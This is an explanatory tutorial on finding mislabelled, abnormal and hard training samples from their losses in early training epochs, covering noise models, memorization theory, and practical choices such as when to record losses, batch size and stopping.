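# Finding mislabelled and abnormal training samples from their losses in early epochs

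## Losses, epochs and kinds of bad sample

A machine-learning classifier learns from a training set, a large collection of samples, such as photographs, each labelled with its class. Some labels are wrong because crowdworkers make mistakes, and programs that label images from the surrounding text on a web page make more. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) reports that over 5% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections, and under 0.5% in the smaller, cleaner sets that researchers often use for experiments.

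Checking a million labels by hand is expensive. Loss-based cleaning is a cheaper alternative, or at least a way to decide which labels to check first. An engineer trains a model briefly on the whole set, records each sample's loss (how badly the model fits it) during training, and treats the samples with the largest losses as suspect. The method relies on the small-loss heuristic, the rule that samples with small loss early in training are probably correct and those with large loss probably are not. The same idea works on unlabelled data, for example to find abnormal stretches in sensor readings from a water plant.

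### The loss of one sample

The per-sample loss measures how far the model's output for one training sample is from that sample's given target. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the given label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 2.303 when it is 0.1, and 4.605 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An untrained model that spreads its output evenly over ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, so losses in a ten-class problem typically start near 2.303.

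The formula uses the given label, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a photograph of a car is labelled "truck", and the model gives car a probability of 0.90 and truck 0.05. The loss is 3.00 even though the model is right. A large loss is evidence that the model and the label disagree, and either may be wrong.

When data have no labels, the sample itself can serve as the target. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Those few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network reconstructs best whatever many samples have in common. Xia, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Discriminative Reconstructions for Unsupervised Outlier Removal*, used the squared difference between an image's features and their reconstruction as the loss. For time series, a model can instead predict the next readings from the preceding ones,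 and the loss is the gap between the predicted and actual readings. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Time Series Anomaly Detection Models*, used models of both types.

If a model reconstructs three tank-level readings of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 as 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the squared error is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the middle reading had jumped to 5.0 and the model still returned 2.0 for it, the error would be 9.01. Reconstruction errors are not on the same scale as cross-entropy, and an error of 2.3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the errors of other samples in the same set.

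### Epochs, trajectories and overfitting

At each training step, the program takes a mini-batch of samples, computes their losses and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) used batches of 128 images and trained for 200 epochs. A cleaning run needs far fewer epochs. These are trial epochs, run only to obtain losses, and training of the final model then starts from scratch.

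A sample's loss trajectory is the sequence of its losses, recorded once per epoch. In an invented example, an ordinary correct sample might have the trajectory 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, and a mislabelled one 2.5, 2.8, 2.6, 1.4, 2.2. The loss update is the change in loss from one epoch to the next, so the mislabelled sample's updates are +0.3, −0.2, −1.2 and +0.8.

Trajectories become less useful if ordinary training runs too long. Large networks have enough parameters to fit every training sample, including the wrong ones, and a model overfits when it does this at the expense of its accuracy on new data. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They replaced half of the training labels with random ones and trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy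 on clean test images was 84.85% at the best epoch, chosen using a separate validation set, and 55.24% at the last.

*O2U-Net* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) reports that mislabelled samples have larger losses than correct ones early in training, because the network quickly fits the correct ones. Late in training, the losses no longer distinguish the two groups, because the network has memorised both. Researchers call this order of learning the memorization effect, and it is the reason for looking at early epochs. Anomaly detectors have the same problem. A model that has memorised a pump fault will reconstruct the next such fault rather well and raise no alarm.

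### Mislabelled, abnormal and hard samples

A mislabelled sample has a wrong label on an otherwise usable input, such as a car labelled "truck". An abnormal sample does not come from the process that the model should learn, whether or not it has a label. Seedat and colleagues give the example of a cat or dog picture in a collection of digits. Xia and colleagues show the results of an image search for "clownfish", some of which are unrelated to the fish.

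A hard sample is correct, but the model learns it late. An example is a car photographed from directly above, in a collection where almost every car appears from the side. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) lists the usual reasons: the sample belongs to an under-represented group, it looks unlike the rest of its class, or it lies close to the boundary with another class.

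Seedat and colleagues also draw the distinctions in terms of probability. Mislabelling changes the distribution of labels given the input, but not the distribution of inputs. An outlier lies where the original input distribution has zero probability, so further sampling from that distribution would never produce another. Their "atypical" samples, which are rare but valid, lie where the probability is small but positive. In practice, outliers and atypical samples can be hard to tell apart. For example, Seedat and colleagues count pixelated or noisy images as "near" outliers, even though a pixelated image of a car still shows a car.

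Some samples are both mislabelled and abnormal. *Forget or Fine-tune?*, a 2026 comparison of methods for correcting noisy labels, includes open-set noise, in which a sample's true class is not among the permitted labels.

Under the definition in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, an image of a dog labelled "7" in a dataset of digits is an open-set case. The image is abnormal, and no digit label would be correct for it.

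A loss value alone does not show which kind of sample produced it. A loss of 3.0 after two epochs could belong to the car with the wrong label, the dog among the digits, or the car seen from above. Forouzesh and Thiran note that hard and mislabelled samples share high loss, low confidence and late learning, the traits that most detection methods look for. But the kinds call for different treatment: outliers are candidates for removal, whereas Seedat and colleagues advise keeping atypical samples and perhaps collecting more of them. Removing hard samples can also keep the classifier from learning where the boundary between two classes lies. According to Seedat and colleagues, scores of this type cannot show which kinds a dataset contains, so someone has to look at the samples or use other information.

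### How labels go wrong

To test a cleaning method, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they often corrupt a clean dataset themselves. They describe the corruption with a transition matrix T, whose entry T(i,j) is the probability that a sample of true class i carries label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The noise rate is the share of the training set that is mislabelled or abnormal. If label errors are the only problem and every diagonal entry is 0.6, the expected noise rate is 40%. Gui and colleagues give a rate of roughly 20% for WebVision, a set of 2.4 million images from Flickr and Google searches.

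Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, changes a label to each of the other classes with equal probability. With c classes and noise rate e, that probability is e/(c−1). Han and colleagues exclude the true class from the draw, as this formula does, while Gui and colleagues draw from all ten classes of CIFAR-10. One draw in ten then restores the correct label, so a nominal noise rate of 50% leaves about 45% of the labels wrong.

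Pairwise noise mislabels some samples of each class as one other class, usually the next on the list. Structured noise mislabels samples as a similar class. In the CIFAR-10 version, some trucks are labelled as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats, while the other classes stay clean. Many papers call both types asymmetric.

The pattern of label noise can matter more than its rate. Han and colleagues compare two cases with five classes. Under uniform noise at 50%, half the samples of a class keep the correct label and each of the four wrong labels gets 12.5%, so the correct label leads by 37.5 percentage points. Under pairwise noise at 45%, fewer samples are mislabelled, but those in a given class all get the same wrong label, so the lead shrinks to 10 points.

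A single transition matrix gives all samples of a class the same probability of each wrong label, but human annotators mislabel some samples more often than others. A carelessly written 1 is more likely to be labelled 7 than a neatly written 1 is. In instance-dependent noise, the probabilities therefore depend on the input. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), each sample has its own vector of transition probabilities instead of a row of a shared matrix. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats instance-dependent noise as closer to real annotation errors, and generates it from a model's own predictions and uncertainty.

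Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods in more than 14,000 experimental set-ups and found uniform label errors and far outliers much easier to identify than instance-dependent label errors and atypical samples. They also found that earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on uniform noise. A good result on uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that a method will find labels that people got wrong for understandable reasons.

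### The procedure and how to measure it

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Trial run: train a model for a few epochs on the full training set, bad samples included.
2. Record: store the loss of every sample at every epoch.
3. Score: reduce each loss trajectory to one or two numbers, such as its mean.
4. Threshold: choose a cut-off and flag the samples whose scores exceed it.
5. Act: remove the flagged samples, correct their labels, or keep the inputs and drop the labels. Then train the final model from scratch.

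Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, stress that detecting mislabelled samples is separate from handling them afterwards. The same suspected samples can be deleted or sent to a human annotator, and a better detection score helps in both cases.

Two measures describe the quality of that list. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of all bad samples that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are bad, and the filter flags 150, of which 80 are bad. Coverage is 80% and precision is 53%. A lower cut-off would flag more samples, so coverage would rise or stay the same, and precision would usually fall. Pickler and colleagues report the false negative rate, which is 1 minus coverage, or 20% in this example. They flag as many samples as there are bad ones, so their precision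 and coverage are equal.

Han and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both use "precision" for the share of correct labels in the data they keep, so published figures need some care. In the example, the filter keeps 850 samples, 830 of them good, which gives a precision of 97.6% in this sense. Keeping every sample would already give 90%, and the filtered data still contains a fifth of the bad samples.

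The procedure developed over several years. In 2015 Xia and colleagues treated images with large reconstruction errors as outliers, trained the autoencoder further on the remaining images, and repeated the two steps until the division stopped changing. Co-teaching, introduced by Han and colleagues in 2018, selects small-loss samples while training a classifier. It trains two networks together, and in every mini-batch each network updates its parameters only on the samples with the smallest loss under the other network. The networks start from different random parameters and tend to make different mistakes, and exchanging selections keeps each network from training directly on its own wrong selections. Over the first ten epochs, the share of each batch used for training falls from nearly all to 1 minus the noise rate, so that wrong labels are excluded before the networks memorise them. On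 CIFAR-10 with 45% pairwise noise, Co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 72.62%, against 49.50% for ordinary training. However, it selects samples separately in each batch and does not produce a ranking of the dataset. O2U-Net, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2019, ranks samples by their average loss over many epochs, removes those with the highest averages and retrains from scratch. In 2022 Li and colleagues, who cite the 2015 autoencoder work as a forerunner, added a second score beside the mean loss, called update variability, which is the standard deviation of a sample's loss updates.

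## Why bad samples tend to have larger losses early in training

At the start of training, every sample has about the same influence on the model's parameters. Samples that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, so their effects add up and the model learns common patterns first. A sample that contradicts those patterns, or has little in common with the rest, keeps a large loss until the model memorises it individually.

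### How common patterns dominate the first steps

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy, a training step on one sample raises the given label's score in proportion to 1 minus that label's predicted probability. It lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's predicted probability.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) write the gradient for a whole network as the average of J(p − y) over all samples, where p is the list of predicted probabilities for a sample, y is a list with 1 at the given label and 0 elsewhere, and J describes how the parameters affect that sample's scores. A wrong label changes only y. Similar inputs tend to have similar J, so their contributions to the gradient reinforce each other when their labels agree and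 partly cancel when the labels differ.

Suppose a ten-class training set contains 100 photographs of cars, of which 64 are labelled "car" and 4 carry each of the nine other labels. An untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each correct label then raises the car score by 0.9 units, or 57.6 in total, while the 36 wrong labels lower it by 0.1 each, or 3.6 in total, for a net change of +54. For the truck score, the 4 "truck" labels contribute +3.6 and the other 96 labels contribute −9.6, for a net change of −6. If the model treats all the cars alike at this stage, the probability of "car" rises for every photograph, including the four labelled "truck", and the probability of "truck" drops below 0.1. The losses of those four photographs therefore rise above their starting value of 2.303.

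The pushes balance once the model gives these photographs a probability of 0.64 for car and 0.04 for each other class, the same proportions as in the labels. Training would stop there if the network couldn't tell one car photograph from another, but a large network can, by the background or a scratch in the paint, so training continues. At the balance point, a "truck" label on a car still raises the truck score by 0.96 units, while a correct label raises the car score by only 0.36. The mislabelled samples now have the largest individual effects, and the network gradually fits them using details found in only one photograph. Lee and Chung (2019) make the same point more generally in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, saying that a wrong label makes a sample less correlated with the other training samples, so the network probably has to memorise it.

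The same argument applies to unusual samples with correct labels. The loss on a car photographed from above also falls late, because few similar samples move the parameters in a direction that lowers it.

### Experiments on memorization

A neural network can fit training labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

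The loss took longer to start falling with the random labels than with the true ones, although it then fell quickly. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, training took longer the more labels they corrupted. Their networks also fitted images of random pixels sooner than natural images with random labels, perhaps because random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. This is consistent with the gradient argument, because images of two similar cars with different labels push the parameters in opposite directions, whereas two unrelated patterns of pixels hardly interfere with each other.

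Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks memorise real data the way they memorise random data. They trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 samples. With real data, the network got many samples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random inputs, error rates varied between samples only about as much as chance would produce. Real inputs with random labels did not fit this pattern, which suggests that the networks still found some features shared by several samples.

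The real data in this experiment had their ordinary labels, so most of the samples that the network kept getting wrong after one epoch were presumably hard rather than mislabelled. The experiment is good evidence that learning follows shared patterns, but it also shows that correct samples can have large early losses for a systematic reason.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how long networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. Enlarging the dataset lengthened training much more when it contained random inputs than when all inputs were real, because the network has to memorise each random image separately, whereas another photograph of a car mostly repeats what it has already learned. In a separate test, tiny alterations to the pixels changed the predicted class of many more images when networks had been trained on noise, which suggests that memorisation produces more intricate boundaries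 between classes.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) followed individual wrong labels in a partly mislabelled dataset from epoch to epoch, which neither of the other groups did. It used a small fully connected network and MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with between 20% and 80% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. After five epochs the network still predicted the true digit for most mislabelled images, and the assigned wrong label for at most 3% of them. It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by about epochs 10 to 12, and half by about epochs 18 to 23. Accuracy on test images peaked earlier, between epochs 3 and 6.

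They also used the AUROC to measure how well the average loss separated mislabelled samples from correct ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample has a larger average loss than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled samples predicted as their true class at epoch 5 | AUROC, first 10 epochs | AUROC, first 50 epochs |
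|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 0.977 | 0.722 |

At a noise rate of 20%, averaging over 50 epochs instead of 10 made almost no difference. At 80%, the longer average included many epochs in which the network was already memorising wrong labels, and much of the separation disappeared. These conditions are favourable, because MNIST is an easy dataset and random wrong labels are the easiest kind to detect. The epoch numbers will not carry over to other networks and datasets.

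### Theories of early learning

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues did not rigorously explain the order of learning. It also cites an earlier result that deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only a linear function of the input, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first.

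In 2020, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that a network with one hidden layer fits correct labels before wrong ones. Their proof covers least-squares regression on clustered data in a regime called lazy training, where the weights stay close to their starting values and the network barely learns new features.

Liu and colleagues showed that the effect does not even require a neural network. Their data form two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, one centred at v and the other at −v. A random draw replaces each label with probability Δ, and half of the replacements happen to be correct, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The model is a linear classifier that gradient descent trains with cross-entropy. If the clouds are compact enough and the number of dimensions is slightly smaller than the number of samples, the following happens with high probability:

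1. For an initial period, the gradient steps point largely along v, the direction that separates the true classes. By the end of the period, the classifier predicts the true class of the mislabelled samples more accurately than it did at the start.
2. During this period, correct samples contribute less and less to the gradient, and mislabelled samples contribute more and more.
3. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

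The proof follows the same reasoning as the car example. At first p − y is about the same size for every sample, so the gradient is close to a plain average over samples, most of which are correctly labelled. Once the classifier has learned the direction v, the remaining gradient is mostly perpendicular to v. In a space with enough dimensions, the classifier can use those other directions to fit each wrong label separately. The theorem's early guarantee is fairly weak, since it covers only an improvement over the starting accuracy. Liu and colleagues observed a stronger effect in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. The network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images before it memorised their wrong labels.

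*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Andi Han, Wei Huang, Zhanpeng Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that does learn features, a two-layer convolutional network trained on two classes. Each input combines a signal shared by all samples of a class with random noise unique to that sample. The analysis assumes that the signal and the noise have comparable strength, and that each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal faster than the noise. By the end of that stage, it predicts the true class of every training sample, including the mislabelled ones.

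For two classes, this implies that a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, is a perfect cut-off. The loss is below ln 2 exactly when the network assigns the given label a probability above one half, so every correct sample has a loss at or below the cut-off and every mislabelled sample has one at or above it. In the second stage, the network fits a fixed share of the mislabelled samples by using the noise particular to each one, and the cut-off no longer separates the two groups.

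The end of the first stage can't be calculated for real data, so *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* recommends using validation accuracy as a guide. It also tests a deeper network on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and later climbed to 100%. The predictions depended on wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and on background clutter at epochs 81 and 121. The proof covers only random label flips and two-layer networks.

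Memorization also depends on the wrong labels staying the same from one epoch to the next. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a method that randomly flips labels during training. With this method, memorization of individual samples grows at first but then only fluctuates within a fixed range, while the network continues to learn the shared signal. In an ordinary mislabelled dataset, the network trains on the same wrong labels in every epoch and eventually fits them.

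### How large the loss gap should be

None of these results gives the size of the loss gap in a problem with many classes. Gui and colleagues calculated it for an ideal model, meaning one that minimises the expected cross-entropy over the whole distribution of noisy data. They assumed that every input has one true class and that a transition matrix T describes the noise. The argument has three steps:

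1. If the model gives label k the probability p(k), the expected loss on an input of true class i is −Σ T(i,k) ln p(k), summed over all labels k.
2. This sum is smallest when p(k) = T(i,k) for every k. The ideal model therefore outputs row i of the transition matrix.
3. A sample of true class i with given label k then has a loss of −ln T(i,k).

When two samples both carry label k but one really belongs to class i, the correctly labelled sample has a loss of −ln T(k,k) and the mislabelled one has a loss of −ln T(i,k). The correctly labelled sample has the smaller loss if T(k,k) is larger than T(i,k).

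Gui and colleagues require each diagonal entry of T to be larger than every other entry in its row and column, a condition they call diagonal dominance. The row requirement ensures that the model's top prediction is the true class, and the column requirement ensures that correctly labelled samples have smaller losses than mislabelled ones with the same label.

A real model will not match the ideal one exactly. Suppose each of its probabilities is within ε of the ideal value. The model then gives the correctly labelled sample's given label a probability of at least T(k,k) − ε, and the mislabelled sample's given label a probability of at most T(i,k) + ε. The mislabelled sample still has the larger loss if ε is less than half of T(k,k) − T(i,k).

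In Gui and colleagues' version of uniform noise, a corrupted label is redrawn at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes and a noise rate of 0.4, a sample has its correct label with probability 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and each wrong label with probability 0.04. The table gives the resulting losses for samples with the same given label, with pairwise noise for comparison.

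| Noise | Ideal probability of the given label: correct / wrong sample | Loss: correct / wrong sample | Allowed error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.4 | 0.64 / 0.04 | 0.446 / 3.219 | below 0.30 |
| Pairwise, 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.511 / 0.916 | below 0.10 |
| Pairwise, 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.598 / 0.799 | below 0.05 |
| Pairwise, 0.6 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.916 / 0.511 | order reversed |

The first two rows have similar noise rates, but the gap between the losses is about seven times as large under uniform noise. If the model's probabilities were off by 0.1, the gap would still be at least 1.35 under uniform noise, but it could disappear under pairwise noise of 0.4.

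At a pairwise rate of 0.6, most samples of each class carry the wrong label, and the model learns that label as the normal one. A filter that removes large losses would then mainly discard correct samples. Baygorrea and Gomes saw the start of this effect at a pairwise rate of 0.4. After one epoch, their network predicted the wrong given label for 21% of the mislabelled digits. About 19% would have matched even if the predictions were unrelated to which individual digits were mislabelled. The network had learned the repeated error as a pattern rather than memorising those digits, so some wrong labels can have small losses from the start.

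They also tried an extreme case in which every training label was a randomly chosen wrong one. The diagonal of T is then zero, so an ideal model would give the true class zero probability. The trained network's test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing.

Gui and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10 with a deep residual network and noise levels from 0.3 to 0.6. They averaged each sample's loss over all 120 epochs. Under uniform noise, the losses formed two clear groups at every noise level. Under pairwise noise, correct samples generally had smaller losses at 0.3 and 0.4, but the groups were less distinct. At 0.5 and 0.6, where diagonal dominance fails, many mislabelled samples had smaller losses than correct ones. The results agree well with the theory, although an average over 120 epochs includes much more late training than a short trial run would.

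### Why losses in different classes are not comparable

The theorem compares only samples with the same given label. When structured noise relabels 40% of trucks as automobiles and never relabels automobiles, an automobile has an ideal loss of −ln 1 = 0, while a correctly labelled truck has an ideal loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511. No other class is relabelled as truck, so every sample labelled "truck" is correct, yet all of them have a larger ideal loss than the correctly labelled automobiles.

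A mislabelled sample in one class can even have a smaller loss than a correctly labelled sample in another. Suppose only 30% of the samples in a third class keep their correct label, and the rest are spread thinly over many other labels. The correct samples in this class have an ideal loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.204, while a truck labelled "automobile" has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.916. A single cut-off of 1 would therefore flag the correct samples and miss the mislabelled truck. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Gui and colleagues found that average losses differed between classes, especially under structured noise, so they rank samples class by class.

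### Cases outside the theorem

Gui and colleagues leave instance-dependent noise to future work, but extending their calculation to it shows that understandable labelling errors can have smaller losses than correct labels on difficult images. Suppose annotators would label a particular carelessly written 1 as "7" with probability 0.7, and a particular untidy 7 correctly with probability 0.6. An ideal model reproduces these probabilities, so if both images carry the label "7", the mislabelled 1 has a loss of 0.357 and the correctly labelled 7 has a loss of 0.511.

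The ideal model also assumes unlimited data. On a finite training set, a large network can lower the training loss further by memorising samples. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound may hold for only some of the samples in practice. They assumed that more data would bring the model closer to the ideal, so they trained on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the noisy CIFAR-10 set. With more data, the gap in loss between correct and mislabelled samples grew, and the selected samples contained fewer errors.

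The calculation does not take timing into account. The early-learning theories partly fill this gap by predicting a period in which a network has learned the classes but not the individual errors. They don't prove that a deep network with many classes comes within the allowed error of the ideal output during that period, or show at which epoch it would do so. An engineer has to rely on experiments for that.

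Unlabelled data have no transition matrix, and only the argument about shared patterns applies to them. Generative models learn the probability distribution of their inputs. *ALTBI* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' 2024 observation that when these models train on data that include outliers, the losses of normal samples fall first. This is probably because normal samples are more numerous and lie closer together, so fitting them better reduces the average loss fastest. Once fully trained, these models often confuse outliers with normal samples.

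Cho and colleagues tested how the share of outliers affects this order. They trained a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that also models probabilities, for 100 steps on a dataset with 1% to 9% outliers. The outliers were easier to identify from their losses when there were fewer of them. Their mathematical analysis assumes the early gap between normal samples and outliers rather than deriving it, and shows how removing large losses from each mini-batch can strengthen that gap.

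## Running the trial epochs and recording the losses

The trial run produces a table of losses, with one row for each sample and one column for each epoch. Training programs normally average the loss over each mini-batch and discard the individual values, so the engineer has to make the program keep them. Each sample also needs a fixed identifier, because the program shuffles the training set before every epoch.

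### When to measure the loss

The cleaner option is to run the whole training set through the model in a separate pass at the end of each epoch, without updating the parameters. Baygorrea and Gomes measured losses this way after every epoch, with the network in evaluation mode. Evaluation mode turns off the random parts of training, such as dropout, which disables a random selection of units at each step. All the losses in one column then come from the same model under the same conditions.

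The option that needs less computation is to record the losses already computed during training, as Huang and colleagues did in O2U-Net. However, the model changes after every batch, so each epoch's column mixes the losses of many slightly different models. Suppose the typical loss of a correct sample falls from 2.3 to 0.9 during the first epoch. A correct sample from the first batch then enters the table at 2.3, and one from the last batch at 0.9. This difference of 1.4 comes only from the shuffle, but it shifts a five-epoch mean by 0.28. Over 200 epochs it would shift the mean by only 0.007.

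In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) collect a quantity other than the loss for each sample while the model is still changing. They note that this shortcut requires a small enough learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The shortcut is least accurate in the first epoch, because the model changes fastest then.

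Random augmentation of the inputs adds more scatter to the losses. Image classifiers usually train on images that are cropped, flipped or recoloured differently each time. A correctly labelled photo of a car can have a large loss in one epoch because the crop cut off most of the car. Mixup, a stronger kind of augmentation, blends pairs of images and their labels, so each training loss comes from two samples instead of one.

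Training-time losses do have the advantage that, in the first epoch, the program computes each sample's loss before the model has trained on that sample. Cross-validation extends this to every epoch by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. With four parts, this takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Pickler and colleagues found no consistent benefit from cross-validation, and most scoring methods did better with a single model trained on all the data. Their benchmark doesn't show when it is best to measure losses, because they took the cross-validated scores at the end of each epoch and nearly all the others during training.

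Losses recorded during training are probably good enough for a run of 200 epochs, but in a trial of five or ten epochs it is safer to compute them in a separate pass over the unaugmented samples.

### Subtracting, clamping and smoothing

Some epochs have higher losses than others for reasons that affect every sample. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the epoch's average loss from each sample's loss, so that a loss of 2.0 in an epoch with an average of 1.2 becomes 0.8. If the table has no gaps, this can't change a ranking by mean loss, because it lowers every sample's mean by the same amount, but it does help when some entries are missing. It also removes the part of each loss update that is common to the whole training set. An ordinary correct sample might have a first update of −1.2, most of which is common to all samples.

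Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can dominate a short average. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) therefore clamps the losses before sorting samples into correct and mislabelled groups by the shape of their loss trajectories. It replaces any loss above 2 ln C with that value, where C is the number of classes. This limit is twice the typical loss of an untrained model, or 4.605 for ten classes. A correct sample with losses of 0.9, 0.4, 12.0, 0.2 and 0.1 has a mean of 2.72, which clamping reduces to 1.24.

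Yue and Jha then smooth each trajectory with a five-epoch moving average. They found that the exact limit and the length of the average made little difference, but they trained their networks for 200 epochs. A ten-epoch trial has only six full windows, and smoothing would remove much of the fluctuation that update variability measures, so the engineer should also keep the raw losses.

*Noisy label detection for classification tasks from training loss dynamics statistics*, a tutorial for the dataset-management tool Datumaro, ranks samples by an exponential moving average of their losses. After each epoch, the new average is a fixed fraction of the latest loss plus the remaining fraction of the old average. This requires storing only one number per sample, but it gives recent epochs the most weight, which is a disadvantage once the network has started to memorise. In the tutorial's demonstration,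 which uses ten classes that are easy to tell apart, 12 of 9,469 training images have wrong labels, and 10 of them are among the 12 top-ranked images.

### Model, batch size and learning rate

There is only weak evidence for Yue and Jha's suggestion that small models and coarse training separate the two groups better. They reason that a large, finely tuned model overfits more easily. But when they limited the network by repeatedly pruning 60% of it and then restoring it, this helped in only a few cases. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, it reduced the share of samples they sorted correctly from 97.4% to 88.2%. Huang and colleagues got better results from a larger network. With 20% noise, 95.47% of the samples they flagged using a 101-layer ResNet were mislabelled, against 86.56% with a nine-layer network.

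Pickler and colleagues argue that detection depends heavily on how well the model classifies, since a poor model also has large losses on many correct samples. They tune the trial model on held-out samples with the same label noise as the training set, because someone would have to check labels by hand to produce clean ones. The network intended for the final model is a reasonable starting point, and Huang and colleagues used it in their work.

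Small batches make each training step noisier, which makes it harder for the network to fit the details of individual samples. For this reason, *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) cuts the batch size from 256 to 64 in one set of experiments. Huang and colleagues found that detection was slightly better with batches of 16 than with batches of 128, but worse with batches of 4, because the network then learned too slowly. Overall, batch size affected running time much more than detection.

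A high learning rate has a similar effect. Many training schedules cut the rate sharply partway through, and the network then fits the remaining samples more closely. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* scores samples by the gap between the model's score for the given label and its highest score for any other class. It uses only outputs from before the first cut, at epoch 150 of 300 in one set-up and epoch 60 in another. Yue and Jha lower the rate gradually from 0.1 on a 250-epoch schedule but stop after 200 epochs, when the rate is still about 0.01.

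### How many epochs to run

The trial has to cover the epochs in which the model recognises the classes but has not yet fitted most of the wrong labels. Almost all the losses are still near their starting value if training stops too early, and near zero if it runs too long.

Averaging the losses over several epochs leaves some room for error in choosing the last epoch, because the average still includes the earlier, more informative losses. It leaves less room at high noise rates, as seen in Baygorrea and Gomes's 50-epoch averages.

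A model that has already trained on another dataset needs fewer epochs, because it starts with useful features. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), Zhang, Shou and colleagues trained such a model for eight epochs on 10,788 photographs of the retina in two classes, after reversing 648 of the labels. They summarised each loss trajectory in six numbers, including its mean, and used these to cluster the samples into two groups. The suspect group contained 488 mislabelled images and 492 correctly labelled ones, so coverage was 75.3% and precision 49.8%. The mislabelled images that the method missed were typically blurred or had very small lesions, and looked as if they belonged to the class on their wrong label. The paper has no results for other trial lengths, so eight epochs is only an example.

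The usual way to choose a stopping epoch is to watch the accuracy on held-out samples, which can work even if their labels are noisy. With c classes and uniform noise at rate e, a model whose true accuracy is a matches the noisy labels on a share (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/(c − 1) of the samples. With ten classes and 40% noise, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 54.4% and 48.9% on the noisy labels, so the better model still scores higher. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this rule with 1,000 noisy held-out samples and noise rates from 0% to 80%. On average, the accuracy at the chosen epoch was between 0.3 and 2.0 percentage points below the best of the run. With 500 samples, the shortfall at 80% noise grew to 3.8 points.

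Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs no held-out samples:

1. After each epoch, record the model's predicted class for every training sample.
2. Count the samples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs.
4. Stop once several epochs have passed without a new minimum, and go back to the epoch with the lowest average.

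The model's predictions become more stable while it learns the common patterns. They become unstable again when it starts to fit wrong labels, because this also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled samples. After that point, the network in Yuan and colleagues' experiment no longer reliably classified even half of the correctly labelled samples over eight consecutive epochs.

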